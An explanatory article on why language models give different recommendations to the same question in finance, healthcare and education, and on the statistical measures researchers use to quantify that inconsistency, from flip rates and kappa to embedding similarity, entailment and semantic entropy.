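# How consistent are language models' recommendations in finance, healthcare and education?

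## Why one question can get two answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on the text so far. People ask assistants that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whether to stop a drug, how to split savings between stocks and bonds, or what grade an essay deserves. If someone asks the same model the same question twice, it can give two different recommendations.

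Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, saw this happen with a short patient story. A 72-year-old woman takes apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, because her irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. She comes into hospital with a bleeding ulcer, and doctors seal the bleeding vessel. On day 2 she feels better and wants to go home. Should she restart the apixaban before she leaves? Restarting early risks another bleed, and waiting risks a stroke. The researchers sent the same text to each model five times, in a fresh conversation each time. OpenAI's GPT-o1 recommended holding the drug in three of these runs and restarting it in the other two. Grok 3, from the company xAI, split the same way. (A run, from here on, means one independent answer to a prompt in a fresh conversation,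 and a prompt is the text that the user sends.)

The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025, and both models have newer successors, but the ulcer case still shows why finance, healthcare and education are natural places to study the problem. People act on the answers when they take a pill, move their savings or assign a grade. Often no single answer is correct. Landon and colleagues deliberately picked decisions on which guidelines give little direction and clinicians differ, and much the same is true of a retirement portfolio or a borderline essay. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't work without an answer key, so the only way to find out whether the advice depended on chance is to ask again. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) name the same three fields, along with customer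 support, as ones where users expect consistent recommendations, and they compare an inconsistent model to a professional whose answer depends on the day.

### From probabilities to advice

A model writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text it has written so far. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred of these steps.

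Under sampling, the software draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. Suppose the answer in the ulcer case depended on one token, with invented probabilities of 60% for "restart" and 40% for "hold". Five runs would then split three to two, in either direction, 58% of the time, without any malfunction.

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. The software raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change. At *T* = 0.5 the 60/40 split becomes about 69/31, and at *T* = 2 it becomes about 55/45. As *T* falls toward zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 100%.

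Raising the temperature rarely changes a model's answer when one option has nearly all the probability. An option with a probability of 99.99% at *T* = 1 still comes up in 99% of draws at *T* = 2. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports this pattern from an experiment in which a model rated sentences containing "only" and "even". The ratings hardly changed at any temperature from 0 to 2, with 20 samples for each combination. So if a model changes its recommendation at ordinary settings, it gave each recommendation a substantial probability.

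Setting the temperature to zero mostly stops a model's answers from varying, though some models no longer allow it. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), a test of older small models, exact repeats of a prompt at temperature zero still gave distinct texts in roughly 24% of runs for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) also warns that zero temperature removes the deliberate randomness but doesn't guarantee identical answers, because the servers and their arithmetic add some randomness too.

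Most draws do no harm. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model choosing between "company" and "company's", where the uncertainty is high but the meaning barely changes. A few draws can change the final answer, and Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for these in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). They went through a finished answer from GPT-3.5 token by token, swapped in each likely alternative, and let the model complete the text many times from that point. If a swap led to a very different set of final answers, they called the token a forking token. Some forking tokens were punctuation marks. Their simplest example is the question of who the British head of state is. If the model first writes that the current year is 2021, it goes on to name Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, it names King Charles. In a trivia question, the most likely final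 answer was correct until token 34, when it changed to a wrong name.

GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the pattern also appears in newer ones. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) resampled chains of reasoning from different points and got more varied conclusions when it started where the model's uncertainty jumped. Starting elsewhere usually produced much the same text.

A single token can do this because it stays in the input for every later step, so the rest of the answer depends on it. Bigelow and colleagues point out that the last tokens of an answer are therefore nearly certain, given everything before them. This makes the probability of the final sentence a poor guide to the model's confidence in its recommendation. "I would hold the apixaban" can have a probability close to 100% by the time the model writes it, even if the model would recommend the opposite in two runs out of five.

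Landon and colleagues read finished answers from public chat pages, so we can only guess where the ulcer answers began to differ. Their comparison across models offers a hint. Models that mostly recommended restarting emphasized that the vessel had been sealed successfully, while models that mostly recommended waiting emphasized the time an ulcer takes to heal. An opening sentence about either point could plausibly steer the rest of the answer toward the matching recommendation.

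### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes out long working, called a chain of thought, before it answers, so chance can affect many more tokens. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) describe such a model as a distribution over many possible chains of thought, and argue that studying only one is inadequate for understanding why the model made its choice.

A model usually settles on an answer earlier than the length of its reasoning suggests. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely each final answer was after every step of reasoning. Typically the model moved from passing guesses to one stable, high-confidence answer, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ended. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that some choices can be detected even earlier.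 A simple classifier using the model's internal state could predict whether the model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed that internal state toward the opposite choice, the behavior flipped in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test.

Before a model generates its first token, its internal state depends only on the prompt, apart from small numerical differences. If that state fully determines the model's choice, every run will give the same answer. Runs can therefore disagree only on questions where the prompt leaves the choice open and the early reasoning settles it.

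*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) tested product recommendations backed by web search and found that longer reasoning did not make them more consistent. It measured consistency as the overlap between two lists of recommendations from identical prompts, which is the number of products on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Between low and high reasoning effort, the overlap went from 0.50 to 0.54 on one provider's model and from 0.61 to 0.59 on the other's. The paper estimates that effort itself accounted for a gain of about 0.005 on the first model and a loss of about 0.015 on the second, both well within the margin of error.

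With reasoning models, users have also lost control of the temperature setting. For years, the standard advice was to set it to zero, but users can't do this on several of the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra cannot run without reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave it out. On the earlier Claude Fable 5.1, the temperature must be 1.0 or unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts the setting but ignores it, as the developer Vincent Schmalbach reports from Google's guide.

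Agents are models that use software tools to take actions, such as searching, running code or filling in forms, and use each result to choose the next action. A difference between runs can therefore change the information the model receives next as well as what it writes. An agent that completes a task once may fail on the second try. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces such failures to chance events during execution, ambiguous instructions and variation in the agent's own behavior. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes between consistency in the outcome, in the steps taken and in the cost. The steps matter to an auditor even when the outcome is the same, because two loan approvals reached by different steps are harder to check against a rule.

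AI agents can reach different conclusions from the same financial data. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave research agents simulated data and asked them for a yes-or-no answer on whether returns were predictable. Across 40 samples with three runs each, two runs on the same data disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. With the smaller open model Qwen3-32B, all three runs agreed in only 45% of the samples with no real pattern and 15% of those with a weak one.

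### Four things people call inconsistency

So far the prompt has stayed exactly the same. Agreement between runs with the same prompt, model and settings is called repeatability. People also use "inconsistent" for three other situations, and each needs its own test.

Users rarely phrase a question the same way twice. Wording consistency is agreement between the answers to prompts that mean the same thing in different words. To measure it properly one has to know the repeatability too, as *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows with logic problems about what is in front of or behind what. GPT-5 agreed with itself 93.7% of the time on identical prompts and 85.7% of the time across equivalent ones. GPT-5-mini managed 67.1% across equivalent prompts, which looks like serious trouble with phrasing until one sees that it reached only 75.1% on identical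 ones. About three quarters of its disagreement was there with no rewording at all. (The test repeated only the original version of each prompt, so the split is approximate.)

Answers can also differ because the person asking is different. Prabhune and colleagues wrote two prompts about where to take a master's degree in AI, identical except that one ends "I am a boy" and the other "I am a girl". A consistent model should name similar universities to both. But they also accept that medical advice should depend on a patient's age, other illnesses or pregnancy, and that a tutor should adapt to what the student already knows. Whether the answer should change depends on whether the detail is relevant to the question, and people can disagree about that. For example, a saver's sex may be relevant to a pension plan because women live longer on average, so their savings have to last longer. Agreement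 between answers when one stated condition differs, whether the asker or the style of the prompt, is called reproducibility.

Answers can also change over time through a version shift, in which the provider changes the model or the system that serves it. From December 15, 2026, Google will automatically send requests for its model Gemini 4 Argon to a different model, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. A financial adviser's software that requests Argon will keep working, but its answers will come from Carbon. Default settings can also change. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists differences that appear "without any code change", including a default reasoning effort of medium, where Claude Opus 5 used high. Five runs on one afternoon cannot detect these shifts, so a test has to ask the same question on different dates and record which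 model answered.

### Wording, recommendation and accuracy

Two answers can make the same recommendation with hardly a sentence in common. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run in *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* produced a new text. In *LLMbench* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing model outputs side by side, three runs of one prompt produced texts of 442, 409 and 368 words. Sampling makes such differences likely in a long text. If each of 300 tokens had a 99% chance of coming out as usual, the whole text would be identical only about 5% of the time. The number of texts that change is therefore a very poor measure of how often the advice changes.

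Measured consistency depends on how coarsely researchers classify the recommendations. Landon and colleagues counted "I would definitely" and "I would lean toward" as the same recommendation, which is sensible for a yes-or-no decision, though a doctor might well act differently on the two. They also counted "hold the drug" as one recommendation, although the models that gave it advised waits ranging from 4 to 14 days. A finer classification would have found more disagreement in the same answers. Similarly, an analyst who recorded a portfolio as "mostly stocks" in two runs would miss a change from 60% to 70% stocks.

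Accuracy, unlike consistency, is agreement with a correct answer or an accepted expert standard. If a question has one correct answer, a model that gives a different answer in two runs out of five is wrong in at least two of them. But a model that always gives the same answer may still be wrong every time. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) tested models on project management exam questions and found that scores moved by at most 1.6 percentage points over five runs. The paper warns that this consistency does not guarantee accuracy.

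A model can also get nearly the same score on every attempt while changing many of its answers. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, GPT-3.5 took the same 335 questions five times and scored between 60% and 62% each time, but it gave the same answer to only 67 to 79% of the questions from one attempt to the next. Newly correct answers roughly offset newly wrong ones, so the total barely changed.

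*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* gave each model 107 real cases of liver, pancreatic and bile duct disease four times and compared the recommendations with those of the hospital's specialist team. Gemini 3 Pro was the most consistent model. Its later answers differed from its first in 12.8% of cases on average, and it matched the specialists in 67.3%. GPT-4o was the least consistent, with later answers differing in 30.2% of cases on average, but it matched the specialists in 72.9%. That difference in agreement amounts to six patients, which is too few to conclude that less consistent models give better advice but enough to rule out choosing a model on consistency alone.

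## How consistency is measured

Suppose a researcher asks a model in ten separate conversations whether an investor should hold or sell a stock, and it recommends holding six times and selling four times. On scales where 1 means perfect agreement, one common measure gives these answers 0.47, another gives 0.60, and a third could give them 0.99. A consistency figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used and how many times the question was asked.

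### Counting the recommendations

The simplest measure is the majority share, which is the number of runs that gave the most common recommendation divided by the total. Here it is 6/10, or 0.60. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put each question to a model five times at temperature 0.2. It gives the range of the majority share as 1/*N* to 1, where *N* is the number of runs. The share is 1/*N* when every run gives a different answer.

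When five runs choose between two options, one option must come up at least three times, so the majority share cannot fall below 0.60. GPT-o1 and Grok 3 split three to two on the ulcer case and therefore got the worst possible score, although 0.60 sounds like a mild preference. The minimum is 0.67 with three runs and 0.50 with ten. A fair coin averages a majority share of 0.69 over five tosses and 0.62 over ten, so it makes little sense to compare majority shares from studies with different numbers of runs or options.

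The majority share also doesn't reflect how the other runs divided. If the other four runs had split among selling, selling half, buying more and waiting for the next earnings report, the share would still be 0.60.

Pairwise agreement compares every run with every other run. If *n* runs gave a particular answer, they form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreeing pairs. The six "hold" runs form 15 and the four "sell" runs form 6, so 21 of the 45 pairs agree, which is 0.47. Pairwise disagreement is the rest, 0.53. If the four dissenting runs had all given different answers, pairwise agreement would drop to 15/45, or 0.33. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the same formula to five runs, which make ten pairs, to test whether a model translates a written requirement into the same logical formula each time. A fair coin averages 0.50 on this measure however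 many times one tosses it, which makes it easier to compare studies with different numbers of runs. But the measure treats all differences alike, so "sell" is as far from "sell half" as it is from "buy more".

The most common answer can change under different sampling settings, even when it has a high majority share. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) drew 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1-mini under each of two sampling conditions and compared the most common answers. They differed in 40% of comparisons on a set of graduate-level science questions and in 82% on competition mathematics, where answers are open-ended and votes are often split among many candidates. On the science questions, even when at least 98% of a batch agreed, the other condition produced a different most common answer 17% of the time. Chance alone would almost never change the result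 of a near-unanimous batch of 50, so the change of conditions probably mattered.

### Flip rates

The flip rate is the share of cases whose recommendation changed at least once across the runs. It is easy to explain to a patient or a client, but it rises with the number of runs. If a model gives one recommendation for a case 90% of the time and the opposite one 10% of the time, five runs all agree with probability 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵, or 59%, and ten runs all agree with probability 35%. A test made up entirely of such cases would have a flip rate of 41% with five runs and 65% with ten, though the model is the same. Pairwise disagreement, the probability that two runs give different recommendations, is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 in both tests.

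| True split between two recommendations | Flip rate, 5 runs | Flip rate, 10 runs | Flip rate, 100 runs | Pairwise disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 / 1 | 5% | 10% | 63% | 0.02 |
| 95 / 5 | 23% | 40% | 99% | 0.10 |
| 90 / 10 | 41% | 65% | nearly 100% | 0.18 |
| 70 / 30 | 83% | 97% | nearly 100% | 0.42 |
| 50 / 50 | 94% | 99.8% | nearly 100% | 0.50 |

With many runs, the flip rate no longer distinguishes a model that almost always gives the same advice from one that chooses at random. A flip rate is therefore nearly useless unless the number of runs is also reported.

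Papers also use "flip rate" for different quantities. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) studied models that judge other models' answers and computed the flip rate over pairs of runs, which makes it the same as pairwise disagreement. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) counts a flip when rewording the question changes whether the answer is correct. It uses a separate "non-determinism rate" for the share of questions whose reworded versions produce at least two different answers.

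Ayyagari also splits the flip rate into the share of items on which the judge's verdict ever changes and how often it changes on those items. Over ten runs at temperature zero on a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at all, which is close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that its verdict changed on only about one item in eight. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 29 tasks. Both had mean flip rates near 14%, but many questions had a flip rate of zero while others came close to 50%, so the mean is a poor guide to how consistent either model is on a particular question.

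The total agreement rate measures how often repeated runs agree. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, define TARr@N as the percentage of questions for which all *N* runs produced exactly the same text, and TARa@N as the percentage for which the final answer, extracted from the text by a program, was the same. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as different under TARr but the same under TARa. On one task, GPT-4o's ten runs gave the same answer to 95% of questions but did not produce identical text for any of them. TARa is the relevant rate for advice. The flip rate is 100% minus TARa, so both depend on the number of runs.

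In the hold-or-sell example, the question counts as a failure under both versions, and it would also count as one if nine runs had said "hold" and one had said "sell".

TARa also depends on the program that extracts the answers. Atil and colleagues admit that much of their program was hard-coded, which limits its use elsewhere. When Ayyagari asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its verdicts as free text, the program could not parse about 24% of them, and later tests required the model to fill in a fixed form. The same runs give different consistency figures depending on whether a researcher drops unreadable answers or counts them as a third option.

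### Correcting for chance

If a model recommends holding nearly every stock, its runs will agree most of the time whether or not its answers depend on the stock. Kappa is meant to correct for this. It is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). In Fleiss' kappa, the version for many runs, observed agreement is the share of pairs of runs that agree, averaged over all cases. Expected agreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the pooled answers to all cases match.

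Kappa has to be calculated over many cases, because for a single case it equals −1/(*N* − 1) whatever the split. Our six-to-four example and a nine-to-one split both give −0.11.

If nine more stocks are added and all ten runs agree on each of them, average pairwise agreement rises to 0.95, whichever answers the runs agree on. Kappa, however, depends on those answers. If the runs answer "hold" for all nine, 96% of all answers are "hold", expected agreement is 0.92, and kappa is only 0.31. If they answer "hold" for four and "sell" for five, expected agreement falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.89.

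Kappa can be low in real data even when raters usually agree. In *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), a model labeled research papers, and the researchers repeated the whole process ten times. Raters agreed 92% of the time on whether a data repository was available, with a kappa of 0.36. They agreed only 69% of the time on whether the paper cited its data, but kappa was higher, at 0.49. A low kappa can therefore mean that the model is erratic or just that nearly all the cases have the same answer. Reporting raw agreement and the share of each answer alongside kappa lets readers tell which.

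### Numbers: portfolio shares and grades

If the advice is a number, such as a percentage in stocks or a mark out of 100, counting matches is too crude. Suppose six runs recommend 60% in stocks and four recommend 70%. The standard deviation is 5.2 percentage points. It is calculated by squaring each run's distance from the average, adding up the squares, dividing by one less than the number of runs and taking the square root. The mean absolute difference is the average gap across all pairs of runs. Here 24 of the 45 pairs differ by 10 points and the rest match, so it is 5.3 points.

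Suppose a second model recommends 60% in nine runs and 10% in the other. Its pairwise disagreement is 0.20, against 0.53 for the first model, so it is the more consistent of the two by that measure. But its standard deviation is 15.8 points, three times the first model's, because squaring gives extra weight to the outlier. Its mean absolute difference is 10 points. The second model is probably more dangerous for a saver.

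Neither measure accounts for thresholds. Marks of 49 and 51 are close, but if the pass mark is 50, the student fails with one and passes with the other. Marks of 71 and 89 are much further apart, yet the student passes with either. A grading study should therefore count changed decisions as well as measure spread.

The intraclass correlation compares the noise between runs with the real differences between cases. It is *B*/(*B* + *W*), where *B* is the variance between cases and *W* is the variance between runs on the same case. The first model's *W* is 5.2 squared, about 27. If its clients range from cautious retirees to young savers, so that their average recommended shares have a standard deviation of 20 points, *B* is 400 and the correlation is 0.94. If the clients are similar, with a standard deviation of 3 points, *B* is 9 and the correlation is 0.25, even though the advice to each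 client is just as noisy. In the same way, a test that mixes very strong and very weak essays will produce a higher correlation than one made up of borderline essays, where consistency matters most.

### Lists

An assistant often recommends several things at once, such as five funds or a set of drugs. The usual measure of consistency is then the Jaccard index, the overlap described earlier for product recommendations. If an assistant recommends funds A, B, C, D and E in one run and A, B, C, F and G in another, the two lists share three of the seven funds named, so the index is 0.43. The same calculation works for the orders that a clinical agent places.

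The Jaccard index divides the number of items two lists share by the number of distinct items in both. It ignores order, so moving a fund from first place to last does not change the score. It falls when one list is longer than the other. If one run names three drugs and another names the same three and three more, the index is 0.50, although the runs may not conflict. It also counts every item equally, so replacing a safe drug with a dangerous one lowers the index as much as replacing it with another safe one. *ChatGPT Performance Deteriorated in Patients with Comorbidities When Providing Cardiological Therapeutic Consultations* used the index on repeated lists of heart medication and found an average overlap of 0.42 between the lists from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models, especially GPT-4, sometimes recommended drugs that were dangerous for the patient.

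A program also has to find the items in the text, and it can make large errors. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, reanalyzed studies of brand recommendations and found that one program had counted the accounting firm EY in 2,912 of 3,750 answers because it matched those two letters inside other words. After the correction, EY appeared in 437 answers.

### Comparing the meaning of whole texts

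Many answers are paragraphs without a clear recommendation. One popular way to compare them is to turn each into an embedding, a long list of numbers produced by a model trained to give similar texts similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

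Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) built the fullest version of this approach for medicine in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*. Following draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, they scored repeatability and reproducibility separately. To measure reproducibility, they varied the prompt, using five that told the model to reason in different ways: step by step, through a list of possible diagnoses, from patterns of symptoms, from the underlying biology, or with Bayesian updating, which revises a prior probability with each finding.

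They gave these prompts to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-1B, a very small open model. The cases were 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam, rewritten to have free-text answers, and 90 real patients with rare diseases whose records were not public. They ran every combination of prompt, case and model 100 times at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 912,000 answers. Before scoring, they removed filler words such as "an" and "the".

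Their semantic repeatability score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of runs, rescaled from [−1, 1] to [0, 1] by adding one and dividing by two. For semantic reproducibility, they average the 100 embeddings for each prompt and compare the five averages in the same way.

The other two scores use the model's token probabilities. At each step, the entropy of the next token is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the 30 most likely tokens. It is zero if the model is certain and log₂ 30, about 4.9 bits, if all 30 are equally likely. Internal repeatability is 1 − (average entropy / 4.9). Internal reproducibility uses the same formula, but with the average difference in entropy between pairs of prompts instead of the average entropy.

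The scores varied with the model, the prompt and the type of case. The Bayesian prompt gave ChatGPT-4 its highest semantic repeatability on both sets of cases. Internal repeatability was fairly even, except that two prompts lowered it substantially for ChatGPT-4o-mini. Scores varied less from prompt to prompt on the rare-disease patients than on the exam questions, which Shyr and colleagues suggest may be because complex cases leave less room for variation. The tiny Llama model had the best semantic reproducibility on both sets, so a high score does not show that a model is good at medicine.

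They also tested whether ChatGPT-4's consistent answers to the exam questions were more often correct. For four of the five prompts, repeatability did not differ significantly between the cases it diagnosed correctly and those it got wrong. For the fifth, about patterns of symptoms, higher internal repeatability was associated with correct diagnoses (p < 0.001). Reproducibility had no significant association with accuracy.

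This evidence is weaker than it looks because the accuracy labels came from an earlier study in which physicians had reviewed ChatGPT-4's answers, so they don't describe the 100 new runs. The scores may also be too coarse to detect a link between consistency and accuracy. Atil and colleagues, who compared final answers instead of embeddings, found that accuracy and agreement rose together when the prompt included worked examples, though they compared whole tasks, not single cases.

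Both token-based scores average over the whole answer, so uncertainty in the few tokens that decide the advice barely affects them. If a model is certain of every token in a 300-token answer except for a 60/40 choice between "hold" and "sell", that token has an entropy of 0.97 bits, but the average over the answer is 0.003 bits and the internal repeatability score is 0.999. A model that is constantly uncertain between synonyms would score lower while always giving the same advice.

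Semantic reproducibility has a similar problem, because averaging 100 embeddings removes the variation between runs. If the model split 60/40 under all five prompts, the five averages would be almost identical and the score almost perfect.

### "Give" and "do not give"

For someone receiving advice, the worst kind of inconsistency is a reversal, which can result from changing a single word. Embeddings are bad at detecting reversals. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) compared "Evidence of tumour" with "No evidence of tumour". The cosine similarities were 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96, and the highest came from the embedding model made for medicine.

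If ten runs split six to four between the two phrases, the 21 matching pairs of runs have a similarity of 1, and the other 24 have a similarity between 0.80 and 0.96. After rescaling, the repeatability score is between 0.95 and 0.99, even though the model contradicts itself on whether the patient has a tumor.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested the problem more widely. For the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine embedding models rated the negation as more similar to the original than a close paraphrase that human raters had scored 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. The ninth model scored the two equally. Over a large set of sentence pairs, the negation scored closer than the paraphrase in about 23% of cases where humans considered the paraphrase nearly equivalent, and in 52% of cases where they considered it roughly equivalent.

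Similarity scores can stay high when one of two long sentences is negated. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about grants that "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96. When one of the two sentences was negated, the similarity was 0.98.

Removing filler words before comparing texts could make the problem worse, because some widely used lists of these words include "no" and "not". Applying such a list turns both "give" and "do not give" into "give".

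Two methods have improved results on tests of negation. Cao gives more weight to the parts of the embedding that respond to negation, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) retrains the embedding model on negated and hedged sentences. Asking a language model to rate the similarity does not fully solve the problem. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025), several models rated pairs of reports out of 10, and even the best of them, Llama 3.1, gave overly high scores to pairs that differed by one negation.

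Researchers continue to use the cosine score. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* applied the method of Shyr and colleagues to four sets of GPT-4o answers at temperature zero, and also measured the average distance of each answer from the mean embedding. That distance comes from the same embeddings, so it has the same limitation as the cosine score, which is reasonable evidence that the runs discussed the same topic but does not show that they gave the same advice.

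### Entailment

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Specialized models can estimate whether one sentence entails another. Unlike cosine similarity, this estimate should drop when the sentences contradict each other.

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, measured consistency by running 270 real questions about computer security and privacy ten times on each of five models. Three of the models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, also acted as judges and picked out the sentences in each answer that addressed a checklist of what a good answer should contain. An entailment model compared these sentences in both directions for all 45 pairs of runs, and the average was the question's consistency score. The researchers had checked 50 pairs by hand, and entailment matched their judgment better than two embedding-based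 methods did.

A question counted as consistently answered if its consistency score was above 0.5. Llama 4 answered 97.4% of the questions consistently, GPT-5.5 97.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 92.2% and Qwen3 89.6%. But Llama 4 had the lowest average quality, at 6.71 out of 10, compared with 8.67 for GPT-5.5.

The threshold is low enough that these percentages are compatible with a good deal of contradictory advice. If matching recommendations scored 1 and opposite ones 0, our six-to-four example would get 0.47 and fail, but a seven-to-three split would get 0.53 and pass. Kim and colleagues describe two answers from Claude Opus 4.7 on whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection behind the padlock in a browser, makes a website safe. One answer said HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check on the domain, while the other said it guarantees only encryption. Both scored at least 9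 out of 10 for quality.

Entailment works less well for differences of degree. "Put 60% in stocks" contradicts both "put 61% in stocks" and "put 20% in stocks". Entailment is also sensitive to detail, as "wait seven days before restarting" entails "wait before restarting" but not the other way round. Whether these two answers should count as inconsistent depends on whether the patient needs to know the number of days.

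### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out the groups are. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. It is 0 when all runs agree and at most 1 bit when there are two groups. The hold-or-sell example, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which is very close to that of a fair coin toss, although its majority share of 0.60 looks like a preference. With few runs, the estimate tends to be too low. For example, a fair coin has a true entropy of 1 bit, but estimates from five tosses average 0.83 bits.

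The difficult step is grouping the answers by meaning. Earlier methods needed the model's token probabilities, which providers don't always reveal, and could produce different groups depending on the order in which the answers were compared. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, proposes semantic spectral entropy, which avoids both problems. A language model judges whether each pair of answers means the same thing, and the pairs that do are linked in a network. Spectral clustering, a standard technique, then finds the densely connected groups, even if some of the links are wrong, and the entropy is calculated from the group sizes. Liu proves that the estimate converges on the true value as the number of answers grows, provided that the judging model is right often enough.

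In simulations with sentences about a man's hobbies, where Liu knew the true groups, the accuracy of the entropy estimate depended heavily on which model judged whether two sentences were equivalent. GPT-3.5 Turbo linked 87% of equivalent pairs and 7% of different ones, and its average error in the entropy was between 0.00 and 0.06. Llama 3.2 70B linked 17% of equivalent pairs, and Ministral 3B wrongly linked 77% of different ones. Their errors ranged from 0.13 to 0.49. The method became reliable once the gap between a judge's two linking rates exceeded about 40 percentage points.

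Lists of hobbies are easier to compare than medical advice, and the simulations used 30 to 70 texts, several times as many as most studies of advice collect per question. Researchers also have to choose the number of groups or estimate it from the data. Liu adds that the method cannot handle texts that partly agree. This is a serious gap for advice, where two runs may both recommend restarting a drug but at different doses.

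### How many runs are enough

Ten identical answers from a model show, with 95% confidence, only that it deviates from that answer less than about 26% of the time. A model that deviated a fraction *d* of the time would still give ten identical answers with probability (1 − *d*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *d* reaches about 26%. For *N* identical answers, the upper bound on the deviation rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), which is 63% for three answers, 45% for five and 3% for 100. It takes 59 identical answers to bring the bound below 5%.

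These limits apply to a single case. A study with 500 cases and only two runs of each can still estimate the average pairwise disagreement well, but it can't identify which cases are unstable. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) ran each of its 975 items three times and calls this the minimum, because two runs can only match or differ. It considers three runs enough to detect large instability but not to give precise estimates. Ayyagari recommends at least five, with confidence intervals. But more runs can't make up for too few cases. In Ayyagari's tests, the uncertainty in the models' rankings came mostly from the limited set of prompts, not from the judge changing its verdicts.

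Żatuchin's protocol for brand recommendations uses a pilot study to set the number of runs, instead of fixing it in advance. From the pilot, the researcher estimates *B*, the variance between items, and *W*, the variance between repeated runs of the same item. The intraclass correlation, *B*/(*B* + *W*), is the reliability of a single run. Averaging *n* runs divides *W* by *n*, so the reliability of the average is *B*/(*B* + *W*/*n*). A reliability of 0.80, a common standard, therefore requires *n* = 4*W*/*B* runs, and 0.90 requires 9*W*/*B*.

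The number of runs needed depends heavily on what is being compared. Across 250 different questions, the number of brands in an answer varied so much from question to question that a single run had a reliability of 0.84. Across five versions of one question about gifts, put to Gemini, five runs reached only 0.27. The formula gave an estimate of 56 runs for that comparison, with a lower bound of 19 and no upper bound, because the data were consistent with no difference between the five versions. Żatuchin withdrew the fixed numbers of runs recommended in the paper's first version after finding that a step in the analysis had replaced the real data with synthetic data.

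Comparing two conditions, such as a male and a female asker, takes even more runs. In Żatuchin's simulation with one model and one prompt, a standard test with five runs per condition detected a large difference in the number of brands only 15 to 19% of the time. Reaching the usual target of 80% took 15 to 25 runs, and a medium difference took 30 or more. A study that finds no difference with five runs per group is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

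All five reanalyzed datasets come from Żatuchin's group, which is affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the protocol. But three outside datasets also supported the reliability formula, matching its predictions in 37 of 39 comparisons. The evidence covers only brand recommendations.

Cost rarely prevents researchers from measuring consistency. Żatuchin estimates that asking each of three models 250 questions 15 times costs about $56, at half a cent per answer. Long answers from reasoning models would cost more.

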